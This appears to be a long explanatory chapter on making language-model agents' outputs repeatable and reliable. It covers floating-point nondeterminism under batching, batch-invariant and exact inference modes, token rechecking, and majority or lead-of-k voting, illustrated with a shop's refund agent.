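Google (2026) deprecated all three settings in July. Schmalbach reports in a blog post about Google's migration guide that Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite accept requests containing the settings but ignore the settings themselves. This is riskier than returning an error, because a shop could request a temperature of zero, receive normal replies and never learn that the agent was still sampling.

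Another way to make outputs repeatable is to set a seed, which fixes the pseudorandom numbers used for sampling. The same prompt and seed should then produce the same draws. OpenAI promises only a best effort at this and has deprecated its seed setting, according to its *Create chat completion* reference. Google Cloud also promises a best effort but no guarantee, according to its *Content generation parameters* page. An operator that runs an openly available model on its own machines can still choose any of these settings.

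### The case against determinism

Joshi and colleagues argue that removing randomness does more harm than good. They are responding to Thinking Machines Lab, a company that showed how a server can return identical outputs for identical prompts. In their view, relying on a single fixed output rewards models for memorizing benchmarks, hides abilities that appear only when a model tries several answers, reduces many lines of reasoning to a single fragile one, and makes models look safer than they are. They accept that deterministic modes are useful for debugging and for checking that an update hasn't changed a system's behavior.

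Their warning about safety is sound when a company tests a model with greedy decoding but deploys it with sampling. If the agent breaches on 2% of sampled runs, a single greedy run may well show nothing, whereas 50 sampled runs have a 64% chance of including at least one breach. If the company also deploys with greedy decoding, a breach that greedy decoding doesn't produce in testing won't happen on that prompt, but it could still happen with wordings the company hasn't tested. Sampling is still a useful test here, because a breach in a few sampled runs may mean that the wrong token is nearly as probable as the right one and that a new wording could put it ahead. The company could measure this gap from the token probabilities, but OpenAI doesn't provide them for GPT-6 Astra.

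Joshi and colleagues also point out that determinism makes any successful attack repeatable. A customer who finds a wording that produces an $800 refund could use it every time. Sampling would make the wording less dependable, although the customer could keep trying.

Their rewording experiment gives weaker support. The Claude model kept 85% to 91% of its accuracy with sampling, compared with 79% to 82% with greedy decoding. But the sampling figure came from a majority vote over ten answers and the greedy figure from a single answer, so the comparison mixes the effect of randomness with the effect of voting. If a model gave only the label, greedy decoding would pick the most probable label, and so would a vote over enough samples. The gap therefore probably comes from answers in which the model wrote text before the label, because different samples could reach the label through different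 text.

The arguments about hidden abilities and lost lines of reasoning are likewise objections to relying on one greedy answer, not to repeatability. With a fixed seed and exactly repeatable computation, a system could draw the same ten varied answers and reach the same vote on every run.

In a more direct test, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran three agents with sampling and then with greedy decoding on a server set up to give repeatable results, and counted the tasks that each agent completed on all three runs.

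| Agent | All three runs succeed, sampling | All three runs succeed, greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 22.2% | 16.6% |
| OpenCUA | 12.5% | 18.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 15.2% | 20.5% |

Greedy decoding made Qwen less reliable and the other two agents more reliable, so its effect has to be measured for each model. None of the three became fully consistent. Qwen succeeded on 29.3% of single greedy runs but on all three runs for only 16.6% of tasks. The two figures would be equal if every run of a task had the same outcome. Because greedy decoding removed the randomness from the model's side, the remaining variation probably came from the desktop, where a small difference in what the agent saw could change its actions.

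## Why greedy decoding still varies between runs, and how to make it exact

On most servers, the same prompt can produce different text from run to run even under greedy decoding, because the logits shift slightly with the number of other requests the server is handling. If two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny shift can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the response may then differ. Engineers can prevent this by making the computation exactly repeatable, and one recent system does so while adding only 4% to 17% to the time per token. If the model breaks a commitment in response to a prompt, such a system will reproduce the breach every time it runs that prompt.

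### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store fractional numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and records separately where the decimal point goes. After each addition, the computer rounds the result to fit. Suppose it keeps three digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds the 4s to 1,000 one at a time, each result of 1,004 rounds back to 1,000. If it adds the two 4s together first and then adds 8 to 1,000, the true sum of 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, meaning that grouping the same numbers differently can change their sum.

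Many language models run in a format about as coarse as this example, bfloat16 (BF16), which has 16 bits and holds between two and three decimal digits. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in different orders. The result depends on the order in BF16 but not in FP32, a 32-bit format with about seven digits. Order can still matter in FP32, as it does when they add 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, but the differences are smaller.

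Each logit is computed through a long series of sums, many with thousands of terms. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) measured how much changing the order of addition shifts the gap between the top two logits in a small Qwen model. In BF16, the gap stayed exactly the same at about half of the steps and moved by at least 0.0625 at the others.

### Why the order changes with server load

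Servers process many customers' requests together in a batch because this uses the hardware more efficiently. The hardware is usually a graphics processor (GPU), which has many cores working in parallel and runs each operation as a small program called a kernel. With a large batch, the kernel can give each core complete sums to work out by itself. With a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits each long sum among several cores and then adds their partial results. This is faster, but it groups the numbers differently. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, which a customer can't see, so the grouping changes unpredictably from the customer's side.

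Some GPU programs add results in the unpredictable order that parallel threads finish, but a language model typically uses none of them when it generates text. Many engineers had blamed this order for the variation between runs, an explanation Horace He rejects in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). He multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got bit-for-bit identical results, although the GPU used both floating-point numbers and parallel cores. A server that received exactly the same set of requests twice would return the same outputs.

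Later measurements support this explanation. As a control, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran each text twice on its own, and no token changed in any valid run. When they compared single runs with batches of 16, 32 and 64, all three batch sizes gave the same number of changed tokens and the same spread of shifts. The software probably used the same order of addition for all three, as random timing would be unlikely to produce this match.

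They also found that the problem can appear at one text length and not at another. With texts of 512 tokens, their model gave identical results at every batch size they tried. With texts of 384 tokens, it did so at a batch size of 32 but not at 8 or 16. A team that tested its agent only on texts of 512 tokens would wrongly conclude that its server was exact.

### How a near-tie becomes a different text

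Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per response. The model produced 80 distinct responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, ending with Feynman's date of birth and the word "in". At the 103rd token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

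Such a flip requires a near-tie. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, state the exact condition. For the refund, where "80" leads and "74" is its rival, the rival overtakes when

(change in logit of "74") − (change in logit of "80") > lead of "80"

Suppose the logit of "80" is 0.1 higher than that of "74". If a busier server raises the logit of "74" by 0.07 and lowers that of "80" by the same amount, the combined shift of 0.14 exceeds the lead, and the agent writes "74". In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, a difference of about 0.125 in logits. In another set-up, "have" was ahead by a hundredth of a percentage point.

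Few tokens flip, but even a low rate can change most long responses. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compared batched runs of five models with a repeatable reference and found that between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens flipped, counting only up to the first difference in each text. If flips were independent, a rate of 0.5% per token would change about 63% of 200-token responses.

After a flip, every later token depends on a different preceding text. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared the outputs of requests run one at a time with those of the same requests run on a busy server. The two outputs typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but after that most pairs had almost no matching tokens before they differed again.

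Many of these differences are harmless, such as the one between "Queens" and "New York City", but others change the answer. In an experiment in *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026), changing only the load on a server altered its answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. Du and colleagues ran models in BF16 and in FP16, another 16-bit format, and found digits among the flipped tokens eight times more often than their share of the text would predict. For one small Qwen model, 19% of answers switched between right and wrong, although total accuracy moved only from 27% to 28%. For a Llama model given prompts in its usual chat format, 2% switched. In the shop, a flip in the agent's reasoning could lead it to interpret the postage rule differently and, many tokens later, to answer "74" with confidence.

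### Fixing the order of addition

The direct remedy is batch invariance, which means that a request's result does not depend on which other requests the server processes with it. Most operations in a language model handle each number separately and are already batch-invariant. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the three that add up long lists of numbers so that they are too.

Normalisation rescales the numbers that represent each token, using the sum of their squares. The batch-invariant kernel computes each token's whole sum on a single core. This leaves some cores idle when the batch is small, but the lab accepts the delay because small batches finish quickly.

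Matrix multiplication makes up most of the computation. Ordinary software divides the result into tiles and gives each core a tile. When there are too few tiles for all the cores, it changes the tile size or splits the sums. The lab's kernel uses the same arrangement for every batch size, which the lab said made it about 20% slower. Gond and colleagues measured a much larger loss for one common matrix shape, where the batch-invariant kernel peaked at 194 trillion operations per second and the standard one at 527 trillion.

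Attention, which lets each token draw on earlier ones, is the hardest to fix because its sums run over the whole preceding text. A server may process a prompt whole, process it in pieces, or reuse stored results for the earlier part, and it has to add the values in the same order each time. The lab first arranges stored and new values in one consistent layout, then cuts each sum into pieces of a fixed size. Ordinary software might split a sum over 1,000 stored values into four pieces of 250, or into two of 500 on a busier server. The batch-invariant kernel always splits it into three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

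With these kernels, all 1,000 responses about Feynman were identical. To measure the slowdown, the lab requested 1,000 short responses from a smaller Qwen model on one GPU. The standard software took 26 seconds, the first exact version took 55, and a version with a better attention kernel took 42.

### Exact modes in production software

Two widely used open-source servers, SGLang and vLLM, soon added exact modes. In September 2025, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reported an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang's exact mode. In tests of 50 trials each, the normal mode gave up to 18 distinct outputs, while the exact mode always gave one. SGLang can also repeat sampled outputs at temperatures above zero. It uses the customer's seed to calculate a noise value for each candidate token, adds the noise to the logits and picks the token with the highest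 total. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* lists a range of Nvidia, AMD and Intel processors that can run its exact mode. An earlier version of the page listed only Nvidia's H- and B-series chips.

These modes are not always exact. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines an exact system as one that gives bit-for-bit identical logits at every position whenever the model, set-up, prompt and sampler state are the same. The researchers varied the batch, the way the server divided the prompt, and its reuse of stored results. With a Llama model, vLLM's exact mode passed every comparison, but one version of SGLang's exact mode matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between text generated token by token and the same text processed all at once. With Google's Gemma 3 4B, every exact mode they tried failed some comparisons of every kind. Different logits don't necessarily mean different tokens, and the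 researchers don't regard every mismatch as a bug. But developers shouldn't assume that a setting called "deterministic" covers their own model without testing it.

The researchers' own server, Vosti, comes with a formal proof that scheduling and memory reuse never change the inputs to a request's computation, and that each kernel performs the same operations in the same order. The proof assumes that some components work correctly, including the compiler that turns the kernels into GPU instructions. Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It ran faster than vLLM's exact mode but slower than SGLang's.

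Xin and colleagues' system, Detent, runs at close to normal speed. They noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that results vary because the server switches between kernels, or between settings of one kernel, as the batch changes. Detent finds the few values that drive this switching and fixes them before the server starts. On two large models running across four GPUs, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard software, while the exact modes of SGLang and vLLM took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. If a request doesn't meet the conditions for the fixed settings, the server stops with an error instead of switching kernels, so a refund agent would make no payments until someone restarted the server.

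*CoRun* (2026) instead pads each batch with dummy entries to keep its shape constant. Most standard kernels then add a request's numbers in the same order wherever the request sits in the batch, so the server can keep using those kernels.

| System | Extra time for exactness |
|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, first version | 112% |
| Thinking Machines Lab, improved attention | 62% |
| SGLang at launch | 34% on average |
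| Detent | 4% to 17% per token |

The tests used different models, hardware and workloads, so the rows show only roughly how far the cost has fallen.

### Using more digits

Higher precision makes the shifts smaller, so fewer near-ties flip. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that the smallest shift was exactly eight times smaller in FP16 than in BF16, and 8,192 times smaller again in FP32. These ratios match the number of binary digits each format keeps. Over 32,640 steps, they counted 320 flips in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32.

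Yuan and colleagues gave a reasoning model the same mathematics problems in 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. More than 90% of the problems produced texts that differed between set-ups in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. FP32 needs about twice the memory and time.

Their method, LayerCast, uses 34% less memory than full FP32 by storing the model's weights in 16 bits and converting each one to 32 bits just before the computation that needs it. With LayerCast, the generated texts differed on fewer than 3.4% of problems. In tests by Chu and colleagues, however, it took 2.3 to 4.7 times as long as BF16.

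Neither method keeps the order of addition constant, so both leave a small chance of a flip. But they offer some protection when the hardware changes, which a batch-invariant kernel alone does not.

### Rechecking the tokens

A server can also generate text in the usual fast way and check afterwards that the result is repeatable. In LLM-42 (Gond et al.), the server generates a sequence of tokens, typically 32 to 64, then recomputes them together in a batch of fixed shape so that additions always happen in the same order. If the two versions agree, it releases the tokens. If they differ, it keeps the text up to the first mismatch, takes the recomputed token there and continues from that point. It also replaces the stored results from the fast pass with the recomputed ones, since small differences in them could affect later tokens.

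This lets a server apply exactness only to the requests that need it. When Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests in SGLang's normal mode, the server produced 931 tokens per second. Turning on the exact mode for one request slowed all 11, and total throughput fell to 415 tokens per second. With LLM-42, throughput was 911. A shop could therefore ask for exactness when its agent handles payments but not for small talk.

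LLM-42 rechecks every token of a request marked as exact. MarginGate, from Chu and colleagues, rechecks a token only when the gap between the top two logits is below a threshold. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a threshold of 0.5 meant rechecking 4% of tokens, and 97.5% of texts matched the reference. Raising the threshold to 4 made every text match but required rechecking 18.56% of tokens. A larger Qwen model required rechecking 15.05%, and a reasoning model 49.50%.

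Chu and colleagues timed the methods on one GPU with batches of eight. The table shows the extra time compared with ordinary BF16.

| Model | LayerCast | LLM-42 | MarginGate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 133.4% | 69.9% | 9.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 354.3% | 64.6% | 29.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 346.9% | 50.7% | 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 373.6% | 47.5% | 23.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 345.1% | 72.0% | 84.5% |

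For the reasoning model in the last row, near-ties were so common that selective rechecking took longer than rechecking everything. The prototype also had to restart generation after each correction, which a version built into the server could avoid.

MarginGate's guarantee is weaker than LLM-42's. Chu and colleagues tried several thresholds for each model on a set of mathematics problems and kept the lowest at which every text matched, so a new prompt could still cause a flip at a wider gap than any they saw. A threshold of 4 or less was enough for three of the five models, while the other two needed 8 and 16. In the earlier example, "80" led "74" by 6.9, which looks safe on the first three models but might not be on the other two.

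Du and colleagues used a similar method to make BF16 and FP16 produce the same text. Depending on the model and task, between 49% and 100% of prompts gave different texts in the two formats, even though repeated runs in the same format gave identical texts. Their method recomputes the logits in FP32 only when the top two are within 0.001 of each other, and it reruns only the model's last step. On a small Llama-style model solving mathematics problems, this raised the share of identical texts from 41% to 63% and added less than 4% to the running time. Recomputing the logits at every step raised the share only to 60%, because it also changed tokens that were already the same in both formats. The benefit disappeared with batches of eight or more, so the method would do little for a busy server.

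### Training for wider gaps

Rechecking and exact kernels cost time on every request. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty instead trained the model to produce fewer near-ties. They added a penalty to the usual training objective:

loss = usual loss + λ × max(0, m − gap)

Here gap is the difference between the top two logits, m is the gap the developer wants, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero once the gap reaches m. The developer sets m to twice the 99.9th percentile of the measured shifts, because the top logit could fall by that percentile value while the second rose by the same amount.

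Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same mathematics problems, this method reduced the share of texts that differed between a single run and a batch of 32 from 53.8% to 38.1%, and the number of flips from 197 to 128. Accuracy fell by 2.9 percentage points at this setting and by 1.3 points at the smallest m tested, although the smaller drop could be due to chance.

The remaining flips occurred at the same gaps as before, with a median of 0.125 with and without the penalty. Training changes how often the model produces a small gap, but it doesn't change the GPU's arithmetic. The shifts therefore stay the same size, and a step with a gap of 0.125 is as easy to flip as before. The penalty also doesn't eliminate small gaps, and when the researchers required much wider ones, the model became considerably worse at predicting text. A method such as MarginGate would therefore need about the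 same threshold after training, though it would usually recheck somewhat fewer tokens.

Another weakness of the training for commitments is that the penalty widens the lead of whichever token is ahead, even if it is wrong. If the agent slightly favours "74" when the correct token is "80", the penalty pushes it further towards "74", and only the usual loss pulls it towards "80". The researchers had first tried widening the lead of the correct token, but this created new near-ties when that token started well behind. The training also helped only on the kind of text it used, and the researchers trained only models of about half a billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than those behind most agents.

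### What an exact system can still get wrong

Exact repeatability holds only for a fixed set-up. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a different GPU or software version may give different results, even if each set-up gives identical results on every run. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, kept the model and prompts the same and switched only the attention software. The text changed on 39% to 55% of prompts, depending on the model, compared with under 1% when one of the models ran again with the same software. Reusing stored results for repeated prompt openings changed 30% to 52% of texts. These tests did not use exact modes, but they show that an apparently minor update can change many outputs. Changing the number of GPUs can also alter the order of addition, although *CoRun* describes kernels that avoid this by using one fixed tree of additions.

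A new version of the model changes the weights, so controlling rounding can't preserve the old outputs. After any of these changes, the shop has to test its agent again. To replay an old run, it also needs a record of the whole set-up. Verma recommends noting the versions of the model, the tokenizer (which divides text into tokens) and the server software, as well as the attention software, the number format, the state of the stored results and the batching policy. A shop that rents a model on someone else's server controls few of these, and it can't turn on an exact mode that the provider doesn't offer.

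Even in a fixed set-up, exactness doesn't guarantee that an output is right. Qin and colleagues point out that a system can meet their definition even if it computes the wrong logits or fails to finish a request.

The fixed order of addition is also no more accurate than the orders it replaces. Suppose "80" and "74" are almost tied for a message, so that the agent pays correctly when the server is busy and wrongly when it is quiet. An exact server produces the same number every time, but it may be the wrong one, "74". The shop can at least replay the failed run token by token, find where the agent went wrong and check that a correction works on that message.

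## Sampling several answers and taking a vote

The system can put the same question to the model several times and act on the most common answer. Voting makes use of the variation between samples, whereas an exactly repeatable system gives the same answer every time, even when it is wrong. When errors are random, a few extra samples can make a breach thousands of times rarer, and in 2025 a system that used voting completed more than a million steps without an error. But voting can't correct an error that most of the samples share, and it makes a breach more likely when the model already favours one.

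### Self-consistency

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the basic method. The model writes out its reasoning before each answer, and the system samples up to 40 such responses and keeps the most common final answer. On a set of school mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%. The researchers think this works because several lines of reasoning usually lead to the right answer, while mistaken ones are less likely to reach the same wrong answer.

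Voting can also succeed where greedy decoding fails. In the earlier example, greedy decoding never paid the refund because the most likely single opening, at 40%, was a thank-you note. The two openings that lead to payment have a combined probability of 60%, so if the agent samples enough answers and takes a vote on whether to send the $80, it almost always pays.

Voting has fewer errors to correct in newer models. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 98% of a set of mathematics problems with one sample, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15. Loo considers this a poor return on about 15 times the cost. But at the same rates, a shop that owes refunds would see failures fall from one in 50 to one in 250, which may well be worth paying for. The evidence is thin, because the improvement amounts to at most eight problems and a second model chose the most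 consistent answer instead of strictly counting votes.

### Stopping at a lead of k votes

A fixed number of samples is wasteful when the first few agree and may be too small when the vote is close. The system can instead keep sampling until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and each sample gives the right one with probability p, independently of the rest. Then

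P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

To see why, we can pair each sequence of votes in which the right answer wins with the same sequence with right and wrong votes swapped, in which the wrong answer wins. The winner always finishes exactly k votes ahead, so the first sequence in each pair is (p / (1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the second. This ratio is the same for every pair, so it equals the odds that the right answer wins.

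Requiring a lead of k votes therefore raises the odds between two answers to the power k. A lead of two votes squares the odds, just as halving the temperature squares the odds between two tokens.

Now suppose a model is right 99% of the time and has to make a million decisions in a row.

| Required lead | Chance of a wrong decision | Chance of no error in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically 0 |
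| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 36% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

When a model is right 99% of the time, requiring a larger lead adds few votes. A lead of three takes 3.06 votes on average, and a lead of four takes 4.08. Each extra vote in the required lead makes an error about 99 times less likely, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of decisions. A model that is right 60% of the time needs about eight votes on average to reach a lead of three, and the right answer still wins only 77% of the time.

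### When the model favours the wrong answer

When p is below 0.5, the same formula shows that requiring a larger lead makes the agent less likely to keep the commitment. If each sample is right 40% of the time, requiring a lead of two lowers the chance of success to 31%, a lead of three lowers it to 23%, and a lead of ten to under 2%. If the agent has misread the returns policy and 95% of its drafts wrongly pay $74, then with a lead of three the customer gets the right refund about once in 6,860 attempts.

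The two-answer formula describes the worst case, in which all the wrong votes go to the same answer. If 40% of drafts pay $80 and the other 60% are spread evenly over six wrong amounts, $80 wins easily. What matters is which single answer is the most frequent. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a short proof that K votes return the most frequent answer with probability at least

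1 − (A − 1) × e^(−Kγ²/2)

where A is the number of possible answers and γ is the gap in probability between the most frequent answer and the runner-up. With two answers at 95% and 5%, the formula guarantees 99% certainty after 12 samples. At 55% and 45%, it takes 922. The proof makes no reference to whether the most frequent answer is right.

In practice, most models are right often enough for voting to help. In *SafeLawBench* (2025), majority voting raised the average score of 18 of 20 models on safety questions, while one weak model scored slightly lower.

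A larger required lead isn't always better. In the shop whose customers use 1,000 wordings, the agent breaches its commitment 1% of the time on 980 of them and 51% of the time on the other 20. Requiring a lead of three almost eliminates breaches on the 980 wordings but raises the rate on the 20 to 53%, so the overall rate falls from 2% to about 1.1%. Requiring a lead of 100 would raise the rate on the 20 to 98% and the overall rate to nearly 2%, about the same as with greedy decoding.

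The customer's language can matter, as wording can. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) reports majority votes over the sequences of tools that agents called. In two comparisons, voting raised an agent's agreement with itself within one language by 0.078 and 0.071, but raised its agreement across languages by only 0.052 and 0.053. With voting, a shop's agent might become more consistent within Spanish and within English but still treat Spanish messages differently from English ones.

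### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested the lead-of-k rule on the Towers of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. When leading models had tried to write out whole solutions, they did well with up to five or six disks, but their success rate then fell to zero with more disks.

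The researchers' system, MAKER, used a separate call to gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, for every vote on every move. Each prompt contained the rules, the previous move, the current position and a strategy. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that did not involve it. The model returned its move and the resulting position, and the position from the winning answer went into the next prompt.

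Before the full run, the researchers measured several models' error rates on a sample of steps and estimated what the whole task would cost with each. They chose a lead of three votes, which they estimated would give at least a 95% chance of a perfect run. They drew the first vote for each move at temperature zero and later ones at 0.1.

MAKER also discarded any response that was longer than 750 tokens or wrongly formatted. Most responses were much shorter and had an error rate on the order of one in 1,000, but roughly one in ten responses longer than about 700 tokens was wrong. In one long response, the model misread the position early on and then went in circles until it ran out of tokens. Discarding such responses barely changed the average error rate because they were rare, but it had more effect on errors that clustered on particular steps. If errors had been independent, the first two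 votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two steps in the entire run. The researchers counted far more such steps when they allowed long responses and repaired faulty formatting, and discarding those responses instead reduced the number.

MAKER completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. This is consistent with the formula, which gives about a 99.9% chance of a perfect run if one response in 1,000 is wrong. If one in 100 were wrong, the chance would be 34%.

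The vote settled almost every step within a few rounds, but step 10,241 took 18. The prompt listed each peg's disks from bottom to top. In the published examples of wrong answers, the model read one peg's list from the wrong end, so it moved disk 13 onto a peg whose top disk was disk 2. The researchers found no apparent reason why this step was so much harder than the rest. When they drew more samples after the vote ended, the right answer's lead kept growing, so the model did favour it, though only narrowly.

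### What made the result possible

Each call covered a single move. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, it will get all of a 1,000-move response right only about once in 23,000 attempts, and the responses in a vote would hardly ever match. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost of voting grows exponentially with the number of steps in each call.

The prompt also gave the model the strategy for solving the puzzle, so the experiment measured how reliably it could follow clear instructions. The researchers acknowledge that a short program could solve the puzzle too. In a smaller experiment, they let the system break up multiplication problems by itself. As they raised the number of votes required, its accuracy rose to 100% on five-digit problems and about 95% on six-digit ones. They point out that it is still unclear whether larger practical tasks can be divided into such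 small steps.

Finally, a program could compare the answers exactly, which may have helped at step 10,241. The two kinds of wrong answer contained the same illegal move, but one placed disk 13 at the start of the peg's list and the other at the end. The program counted them as different answers, which split the wrong votes. If it had compared only the moves, it would have counted those votes together against the right answer.

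### Errors that samples share

The formula holds for repeated samples of a single prompt, but p varies between prompts. It may be 99.9% for most messages and 5% for a few, so if one sample is wrong, the others for that message are probably wrong too. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, as the number of samples grows, the overall error rate of a majority vote between two possible answers approaches the share of cases in which p is under one half. For the shop whose agent fails on every message that mentions a gift card and on no others, that share is one in 1,000, and the breach rate stays there however many samples the shop takes.

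In two runs over the same 10,000 sampled steps of the Towers of Hanoi, gpt-4.1-mini never made an error on the same step twice. Errors do recur on some other tasks. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen and Llama models on science and trivia questions and collected the errors that each model repeated in its greedy answer and in all 15 samples. Larger models made far fewer of the errors that vary between samples, but their repeated errors were about as common or slightly more common. As a model improves in this way, voting can correct a smaller share of its remaining errors.

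Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, tested three openly available reasoning models on 150 competition math problems. A majority vote over 16 samples was right 78.4% of the time. When the vote was wrong, at least one of the 16 samples was right in only 43% of cases, so even a perfect judge choosing among the samples could not have corrected the other 57%.

Drawing more samples from the same model rarely helped either. Ma and Zhang drew eight more and changed the original answer only if enough of them agreed on a different one. When they required seven or eight to agree, the answer never changed. They had more success when the model wrote eight programs to solve the problem and ran them. Requiring six matching results corrected 2.6 wrong answers per 100 cases and made no right answers wrong. The same model wrote the programs, so changing the method can expose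 errors that repeated sampling misses.

### Voting with different models

A shop that polls models from several companies can still get shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another set the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

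The effective number of votes expresses what this costs. For n voters whose errors have an average correlation of r, it is

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

As n grows, this approaches 1/r. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten independent ones.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and chose to include items on which people disagree, so some of these errors are debatable. But the panel was worth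 only about 2.5 independent votes on a different reasoning task, where it was right 88.7% of the time and its best member did better.

Other measurements are similar. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to judge product data for online shops, and estimated that they were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so a new family added more than a new prompt. The panel still outperformed each of its members. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, which by the same formula makes the three models worth 1.2 independent votes. An unexpected event raises this correlation by making every forecaster wrong in the same direction, but the typical correlation among human forecasters is only 0.1 to 0.3.

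Choosing dissimilar models reduces shared errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured the similarity of 38 models by how much a file-compression program could shorten one model's text by reusing patterns from another's. They then measured how often each pair gave the same wrong answer on ten benchmarks, after allowing for chance. The score was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different, so about half of the shared error remained.

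Adding a weaker model to a stronger one can also lower accuracy. When Ma and Zhang let a more accurate model overrule a less accurate one, the combination never clearly beat the more accurate model alone. A team with one strong model may therefore do better using it for every vote than adding weaker models for variety.

### Voting on a refund

To apply this to the jacket, the shop could have its agent draft the payment instruction in several separate runs. A program would compare the drafts and send a single payment once one version led by three votes. Each run has to stop at a draft, because five runs that each called the payment tool would pay the customer five times. The program should compare the account and order number as well as the amount, because sending $80 to the wrong account would also break the commitment. Each run should do its own order lookup, because if they all used one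 lookup that returned the wrong jacket, their drafts would all contain the same wrong price.

Voting on the message to the customer is harder. Two good replies seldom match word for word, so Wang and colleagues restricted self-consistency to questions with a fixed set of answers. They suggested it could extend to free text given a good measure of whether two texts agree. Tan and colleagues used such a measure, treating two answers as equivalent if a language model judged that each implied the other.

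That judge can err too. It might group "we will refund $80" with "we will refund $80 once the courier confirms", and count votes for a new condition as votes for the original promise. It might also separate two harmless paraphrases and leave no version with a clear lead. Even the best of Kohli's nine models, which answered much the same kind of question, disagreed with the human majority on 28% of items, many of them deliberately difficult. It is safer for the agent to fill in the amount, date and conditions as separate fields, vote on those, and insert the winning values into a fixed message.

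### Disagreement as a reason to stop and ask

Wang and colleagues found that the winning answer was more likely to be right when a larger share of the samples agreed on it. The shop could therefore draw three drafts, pay if all three match, and otherwise pass the case to staff. If each draft is right 99% of the time, about 3% of refunds go to staff, and the agent makes about one wrong payment per million refunds. When the agent does pay, the odds that the payment is correct are the same as under a required lead of three, but no case needs more than three samples.

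The warning fails when the model is consistently wrong. Tan and colleagues tested a detector that measures how much a model's samples differ in meaning. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the detector scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on errors the model repeated every time. In the shop, an agent that has misread the policy and drafts $74 in 95% of runs will produce three matching wrong drafts 86% of the time, so staff would see only about one in seven of these cases.

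A draft from another model makes the warning more useful. On the questions where one Qwen model repeated the same error every time, a larger Llama model repeated that error as consistently only 9.6% of the time. This doesn't contradict the 60% that Kim and colleagues found, because they counted only questions that both models got wrong, and their models chose from a short list of answers. Even a second model that is too weak to improve the vote could therefore alert staff to a wrong refund. But agreement between models doesn't prove that an answer is right. When all nine of Kohli's models gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent voters of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

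The commitment still applies when a case goes to staff. The customer has to receive the $80 within three days, so the shop needs someone who can settle the disputed cases before the deadline.

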